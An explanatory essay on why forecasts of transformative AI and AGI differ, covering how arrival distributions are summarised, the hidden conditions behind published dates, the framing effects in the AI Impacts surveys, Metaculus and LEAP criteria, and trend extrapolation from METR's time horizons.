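# Why forecasts of transformative AI diverge, and why the most likely scenario may not be reliable

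## What a timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. Most of the public argument is about transformative AI, which would have an effect on society and the economy comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many forecasters instead forecast a similar milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Published dates for these events run from 2027 to the middle of the century, and past 2100 for the most demanding versions.

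Nearly everyone now expects AGI sooner than they used to, but forecasts still differ by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people with "short timelines" thought AGI might take ten to twenty years, and people with long ones saw no sign of it in the next thirty. Today a short timeline means about five years or less, and many defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

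### The current spread

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The blogger Zvi looked at the same evidence in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and put the chance of arrival in 2027 at a little under one half.

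The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave his odds in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given two different forecast windows within six months. Marcus (2026) compares them in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and adds that he himself expects no AGI this decade.

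*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, covers forecasts by larger groups of people. These include forecasts from Metaculus and a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues put the question to thousands of AI researchers. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues checked it.

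| Who | Event | Statistic | Date | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Probability by a date | 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Probable year | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | Probability by a date | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
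| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Probability for one year | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected latest date | 2030 | November 2026 |
| Hassabis, in Marcus | AGI, with all human cognitive capabilities | Single year with a margin | 2030, plus or minus one | Mid-2026 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's criteria | Community forecast | About five years ahead | 2025 |
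| Marcus | AGI | Earliest date | Not this decade | Mid-2026 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | Median | 2038 | Spring 2026 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median | 2040 | November 2026 |
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median | 2116 | 2023 |

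The rows name different events, and some carry conditions, so part of the spread is no disagreement at all.

The last column matters as much as the fourth. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a different milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029.

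Then METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a less than 4% chance to a speed-up that large by that date. Lifland's median date for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

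Hassabis also changed his forecast quickly. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, which Marcus reads as 2031 to 2036. Around June he gave a window of 2029 to 2031, which overlaps the earlier one only in 2031. The survey rows are the oldest in the table, and the same survey's forecast moved by thirteen years between its 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### One distribution, several dates

Each of these dates summarizes, or should summarize, an *arrival distribution*, which is the forecaster's set of probabilities for every possible arrival date, including never. Different forecasters summarize their distributions in different ways.

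An invented example makes the differences visible. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds these beliefs about some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 8% | 34% |
| 2031 | 6% | 40% |
| 2032–2036 | 10% (2% a year) | 50% |
| 2037–2046 | 15% (1.5% a year) | 65% |
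| 2047–2076 | 15% (0.5% a year) | 80% |
| Never | 20% | |

In most published AI timelines, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year rises quickly to a peak and then declines over decades. Statisticians call this gradual decline a long right tail.

Write F(t) for the probability that the event has happened by the end of year t, which is the third column. Then:

- The *modal year* is the single year with the highest probability, the year in which F rises most. Here it is 2029, with 12%.
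- The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. F reaches 50% at the end of 2036.
- The "10% by" date is the first at which F reaches 10%, which happens during 2028. There is no "90% by" date, because F stops at 80%.
- The *mean* is the average of the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. It has no finite value as long as "never" keeps any probability, so anyone who reports a mean has first dropped "never" and scaled up the rest. Doing so here gives 2038.

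The mean also depends more than the mode or the median on the far tail, which forecasters know least about. Spreading the last 15% of the probability over the hundred years from 2047, instead of thirty, moves the mean more than six years later but doesn't change the mode or the median.

The probability of "never" also affects the median. If the forecaster counts only the 80% of cases in which the event happens, the median is 2031, five years earlier than the median of the full distribution. The same person could therefore truthfully publish 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 or 2038 without changing any beliefs. A reader who saw those five dates under five names would probably think the forecasters disagreed.

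Kokotajlo's real distribution from spring 2026 had much the same shape. It covered when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, from the 10% date to the 90% date, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He has since moved to earlier dates.

Ord also grouped the same probabilities by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term was the most likely, even though the most likely single year fell in the current one. Unlike the median, the mode depends on how finely one divides the calendar.

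Ord complains in Forethought that almost nobody hears a single number the way a forecaster means it. "Four years" sounds like three to five, but Kokotajlo's distribution at the time had a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% beyond twenty-five. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Those who worry about AI risk stress that the world could change within a few years, and people with more conservative timelines reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

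Some forecasters give more than one point on their probability distribution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that something of this kind would almost certainly come by 2030. The first forecast is close to the mode of his distribution and the second is close to a high percentile, so a critic who quotes only the first leaves out the one he was more confident in.

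Some disagreement remains even when forecasters consider the same event and deadline. Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) would produce AI more competent than any human expert by the start of 2029. According to Patel, Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. This difference is much easier to interpret than the one between Erdil's 2040 and someone else's 2027. Both men thought it was not a huge gap, and agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

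### Conditions, time horizons and scenarios

A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated assumption holds. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano attaches a similar condition to his one-in-three estimate. Forecasting what will actually happen also requires the probability that the assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so quoting the 60% without its condition overstates how likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

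Many forecasters base their dates partly on a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To forecast a date from time horizons, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be for an automated coder. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which are shorter because the model has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes that benchmark results predict how AI will perform in the workplace. Naam argues that the benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google that show AI managing much shorter tasks at those companies.

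A *scenario* is a concrete sequence of events leading to an outcome. "Superintelligence by 2030" is a forecast of the outcome alone, and it is correct if superintelligence arrives by then, however that happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) summarises the AI 2027 scenario, in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, during an arms race between the United States and China.

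People write scenarios for several purposes, including prediction. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies of defence planners, who prepare for an event because it is plausible, it would matter a great deal and they are not ready for it, without waiting for agreement on its probability. A scenario can be useful for this kind of planning even if its probability is only 5%.

### When a scenario is reliable

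A scenario can be the leading one without being likely to happen, because it only has to be more probable than each of its rivals. We call a scenario *reliable* if its absolute probability is high and comes from a method with a tested record, which is a much stricter standard.

The most likely scenario can therefore be unreliable because its probability is still low. If it has a probability of 15% and no other scenario exceeds 10%, it is the most likely, but there is an 85% chance that it won't happen. It can also be unreliable because nobody has tested the method used to estimate its probability. A model might give a scenario 80%, but if no one has compared the model's earlier probabilities with what happened, there is little evidence about whether the 80% is accurate.

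The low number is a *likelihood*, the probability given to an event. The missing test affects *confidence*, which is how well founded that probability is. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, when a weather service with decades of checked forecasts gives snow tomorrow a 15% chance, the likelihood is low but the confidence is high.

The usual check on such a service is *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the service is well calibrated, it rained on about 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires a set of forecasts whose outcomes are known, which Sarma and colleagues list among the things that AGI forecasting lacks.

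## Forecasts of different events under similar names

The two latest dates in the table of current forecasts, 2047 and 2116, come from one survey, in which AI researchers answered two questions that mean almost the same thing. The 69 years between these dates cover more than three quarters of the table's range, so much of the apparent disagreement over timelines depends on which question a forecaster answered.

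### Capability, deployment and a changed economy

A forecast of "AGI" can refer to different moments. An AI system with some new ability probably exists first inside the company that built it. People then use it in products and everyday work. Measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security come later, if at all. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

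The delay can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet and very capable AI could help deploy itself, but forecasters disagree about how much faster.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Adding the two medians puts widespread use at roughly 2044, though medians don't strictly add. Someone could therefore accurately quote Alexander's date as either 2034 or the mid-2040s, depending on which event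 they meant.

Forecasting very capable AI is also different from forecasting that AI will transform the economy. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues. They showed the same three scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 to economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually good forecasts). Even assuming rapid progress, only the specialists from the AI industry expected annual economic growth above 4%. In some forecasting models, transformative AI is defined as AI that makes growth ten times faster. By that standard, most of these respondents could expect very capable AI by 2030 without expecting transformative AI near that date.

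Forecasts also differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many make up "most". Kokotajlo's spring 2026 forecast used a much higher threshold, the level of top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could do most paid work adequately and still be well short of that level.

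### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers about these dates in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, all of whom had published in one of six leading AI research venues within the previous year. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that the sample wasn't mainly enthusiasts.

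Some participants answered a question about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when machines, without help, "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered one about *full automation of labour*, which exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider whether the machines were feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them, so both sets of answers are forecasts of capability.

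| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | 50% date, full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

It's hard to see how both columns could be right. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one complex task, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The forecasts also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the date for machine intelligence moved one year earlier and the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

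Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them focus on the hardest cases. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out some causes of delay.

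Answers to a separate question give some reason to think the earlier dates better reflect what respondents believed. Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered during their careers. Extending that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 years, which is closer to the direct forecast for machine intelligence (24 years) than to the one for full automation (93 years). This is evidence only of which forecast better fits the respondents' other beliefs, and those beliefs could be wrong.

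Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047. This does not mean that half of AI researchers expect machine intelligence by 2047, although the date is easy to misquote that way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

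Even specialists confuse the definitions. In their review, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to disregard adoption. They also attach the wrong definition of high-level machine intelligence to the AI Impacts result, describing it as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports a survey run in 2012 and 2013. Matching a typical human in most professions is far easier than beating all humans at every task. Plotting the two surveys on one chart because they use the same term would therefore make a difference in definition look like a change of opinion.

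### A year for each probability, or a probability for each year

The format of the question changes the forecast date even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings.

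In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the fixed-years group reached 50% only after 34. A survey that used only one format would have produced a date of about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the format. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. In principle the framing shouldn't matter, because both formats ask for three points on the same curve, and someone with a settled view of the probabilities would give the same curve in either format.

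The most likely explanation seems to be that many respondents have no settled probability distribution and work one out as they answer, using the numbers in the question as a guide. If so, the survey is better evidence of a general expectation (decades at most, with a fair chance of much less) than of any particular year.

Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date moved thirteen years closer, less than the 17-year difference between the two question formats. The formats don't explain the change, though, because both rounds used both of them, and the date also moved significantly earlier among people who answered only in the fixed-probabilities format. The longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

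### The survey from September 2026

AI Impacts has published a newer round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but many people still cite the 2023 figures as the current view of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the 50% dates are now 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. This 56-year gap is the smallest of the four rounds, and the researchers still can't fully explain the gap.

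AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts took its names from.

The bigger problem is that the researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. The 2042 date is therefore what they expected at the end of 2024, when it was about 18 years away. Nobody knows what they would answer now, so the survey isn't evidence that academic opinion has stayed calm through the events of 2026.

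### What would settle the question on Metaculus and LEAP

A forecasting site eventually has to decide whether an event has happened, so its definition can't be as vague as a survey's can. Metaculus uses *resolution criteria*, a list of conditions that a system must meet. It has two long-running questions with similar names, one about "weakly general AI" and one about the "first general AI system".

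The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's latest AGI forecast is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Question | What the AI must do | What settles it | Forecast in mid-2026 |
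|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test, answer common-sense language puzzles, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn one difficult Atari game | One system meets all the conditions | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a long, adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions across many subjects and on programming problems | One system meets all the conditions | October 2032 |
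| LEAP, AGI | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most panelists agree that it exists | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

(A Turing test checks whether judges can tell a machine from a human in conversation.)

Sarma and colleagues say that the Metaculus criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. They think this is because a forecasting site can only use conditions that someone can verify, which are narrower than the general idea of AGI and therefore easier to meet. This probably makes the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

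The ordering isn't strict, however. The stronger Metaculus question includes a robotics task, while LEAP excludes occupations that are mainly physical. An AI that did all office work better than nearly every professional but could not assemble a model car would count for LEAP but not for Metaculus. And since one system has to meet every condition on a Metaculus list, a single awkward condition can delay the date until long after AI can meet the rest.

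LEAP's reliance on the panel's agreement creates a problem, because a forecast of what experts will say differs from a forecast of what will happen. The institute's report on an earlier question, about "rapid" AI progress by 2030, first presented the answer as a plain probability. After criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute restored the question's original wording. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that reality had most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid would have given the same answer if they expected 23% of panelists to disagree.

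### Hidden conditions

LEAP's 2050 also has a condition attached. It is the median date *if* AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The probability of arrival by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 40%.

That is below one half, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. It is the date at which 0.8 times the conditional probability equals 0.5. The conditional probability at that date is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so the unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution.

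The 62.5th percentile falls after 2050, but how long after depends on the shape of the distribution. If the second half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, it would fall around 2062. If that half were concentrated soon after 2050, it would fall earlier. Either way, the panel made a weaker claim than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

The 40% is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across the panel and may come from different people. For example, three hypothetical experts might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 30% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 24% and 81%, with a median of 30%. To get the panel's unconditional median, one would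 have to multiply each expert's two numbers first and then take the median.

The AI Futures Project's early dates also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as those caused by government intervention. Its forecasters stated this in August 2026 and admitted that they hadn't been clear about it before. Their documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Their dates from before and after August may therefore differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

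Conditions like this tend to disappear when a forecast reaches the public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying, without any condition, that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". The same article reports Paul Christiano's warning of a possible mass-casualty disaster or overthrow of the government within six months, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. All three are alarmed, but they are talking about different events, and Cotra is describing what one reading of the evidence would imply, which is weaker than a forecast.

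### Disagreement over the same event

Clearer questions would not make all forecasters agree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence gave a very wide range of dates. In all three rounds of the survey up to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected this technology significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

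A more recent poll found that researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers the same definition of AGI, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. This was a small media poll. Some respondents probably still had different systems in mind, because "a wide range" is vague.

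Participants in the study by Karger and colleagues were less likely to be forecasting different events, because they all chose between the same written scenarios. The average answers of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public were fairly similar. According to Klement on Investing, most of the disagreement was within each group, so differences between professions can't explain much of it.

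A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used past progress as its benchmark, asking for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started above it. If so, most of the superforecasters' doubt was about whether progress would be that fast even with AI that good at research.

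AI researchers are divided over similar questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Sarma and colleagues find the same disagreements among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

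## How the choice of method and settings moves the date

Forecasters who agree on which event to forecast still need a method for estimating its date, and most methods require them to choose several numbers. Different methods have given dates from 2027 to well past 2100 for roughly the same level of AI. Changing one number in a single method can move the date by twenty years.

### Estimating from past failure

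The simplest method uses only the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. It relies on a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose success has the same unknown probability p every year, and at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n+1), and the chance of n+m failures is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n years of failure will continue for m more. The chance of success within those m years is therefore

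1 − (n+1)/(n+m+1).

AI became a research field in 1956, about 70 years ago. With n = 70 and m = 10, the formula gives 1 − 71/81, or a chance of about 12% in the next ten years. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

The forecast from Laplace's rule depends heavily on the year from which failures are counted. Someone who thinks serious attempts began with the deep-learning boom of 2012 counts only 14 years of failure, and gets a 40% chance of success in the next ten years. Laplace's assumption about p, the yearly chance of success, also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which would have been an absurd forecast in 1956.

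Tom Davidson tried to fix these problems with *semi-informative priors*. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson varied the start date, the chance of success on the first attempt and the definition of an attempt, according to a review of timeline models by the research organisation Epoch AI. Lowering the first-year chance from 50% to 1%, for example, cuts the ten-year figure from 12% to under 6%.

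Counting years of researchers' work instead of calendar years has the opposite effect, because the field has grown so much. If the next decade contained as much research as all the decades before it, Laplace's rule would put the chance of success at about 50%. Davidson weighted each version of the rule and reduced the weights of versions that had made early success likely.

Epoch AI summarizes the result as a 6% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who trusts no detailed model of AI progress. But the method uses only the amount of effort that has gone into AI, so it would give the same probabilities if that effort had produced much weaker systems.

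### Biological anchors

For several years, the most influential detailed model was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and its evolution as guides. She then estimated when a company could afford that much, given falling chip prices, more efficient algorithms and a growing willingness to spend.

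The first step was very uncertain. One anchor was the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, which could be as low as 10^24 operations. Another was all the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain, which could be as high as 10^52. Other anchors used the size of the brain or the genome, plus a guess about how much a model must process before it gets useful feedback. The lowest and highest requirements differ by 28 powers of ten, so even if the effective computation available for training grew tenfold every year, it would reach the lowest 28 years before the highest.

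Cotra weighted the anchors and got a median of 2052. Epoch AI compared this with other models available around the end of 2022 and found that models with detailed assumptions about computing and algorithms gave earlier dates than models based on general historical patterns. The historical models also assign much more probability to arrival centuries from now, presumably in futures where AGI needs breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

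Epoch AI's staff also rated how much they trusted each of the five models. One put half the weight on Davidson's priors, while another put 83% on the biological anchors. Averaging the models' probabilities gives roughly a 26% chance of arrival by 2050 with the first person's weights and 41% with the second's.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought it more likely that simply scaling up deep learning would be enough. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's way of estimating training requirements and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It gave a median of about 2040, but the AI Futures Project has since argued that some key settings were far off and that correcting them brings the date to about 2030.

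By then, AI systems could do enough real work for researchers to measure how their performance was changing, so forecasters had more direct evidence and less need to guess from biology.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the measurement that forecasters use most. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it is estimated to complete half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon of the most capable models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

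The calculation has two steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. METR ran each model around eight times on each task. It then fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write the curve is

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k),

where T is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half.

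In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. METR updated the measurements again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relays reporting by The Information, the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

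These figures have several limits. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, although AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Most of the tasks also had answers that a computer could check. The November update added some tasks that need judgement, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

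The human times are not fully reliable, because some are estimates and the measured ones come only from people who finished the task. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, explains why excluding the others matters in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds 30% of the time, the AI is far better than people at these tasks, but its 50% horizon on them would be less than an hour.

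METR also had few very long tasks. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Naam uses company data to challenge the trend itself, arguing that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a forecast that corrects only the starting point would give too early a date, because its growth rate would be too high.

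### Extending the trend

Extending the trend takes a current horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. The number of months needed is

doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current).

Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours, the limit of METR's older tasks. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, would take 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, would take 7.0 doublings.

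| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

All three doubling times come from published estimates of the trend. METR's figures of 89 days and seven months differ mainly because they cover different periods. Forecasters use 89 days if they think the recent speed-up will last, and something closer to seven months if they think it was temporary.

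The newer figures are a starting horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a month-long horizon would be about 7 months away, around the middle of 2027, and a year-long one about 20 months away, around the middle of 2028.

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, so none of this establishes when that could happen. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, Nikola Jurkovic chose a threshold of 1.5 months at 80% success and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long, so reaching it takes another 6.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice of threshold moves the date by more than two years.

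The calculation also assumes that the horizon depends only on the date. Lifland explains on AXRP that the project's models instead make it depend on the computing power and algorithmic progress that go into AI. In those models, a slowdown in investment would therefore delay the longer horizons.

### Doublings that get faster

The trend doesn't have to be a steady exponential. Each doubling might take less time than the one before, for example if AI helps to develop its successors. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then k doublings take

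t × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

When r is less than 1, this total never exceeds t/(1 − r). Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so r = 0.9. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/0.1, or 40 months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon reaches a working month after 12 months and a working year after 21, compared with 14 and 28 months if every doubling took 4 months.

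An infinite horizon here means that the AI succeeds at the chosen rate on any task a human expert can do, however long the task takes the human. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that an AI better than people at every kind of coding would have an infinite horizon almost by definition. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential.

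Lifland also argues that later doublings should require fewer new skills and therefore be easier. A two-minute task often requires some knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't, but someone who can manage a project lasting a thousand years probably needs few new skills to manage one lasting two thousand.

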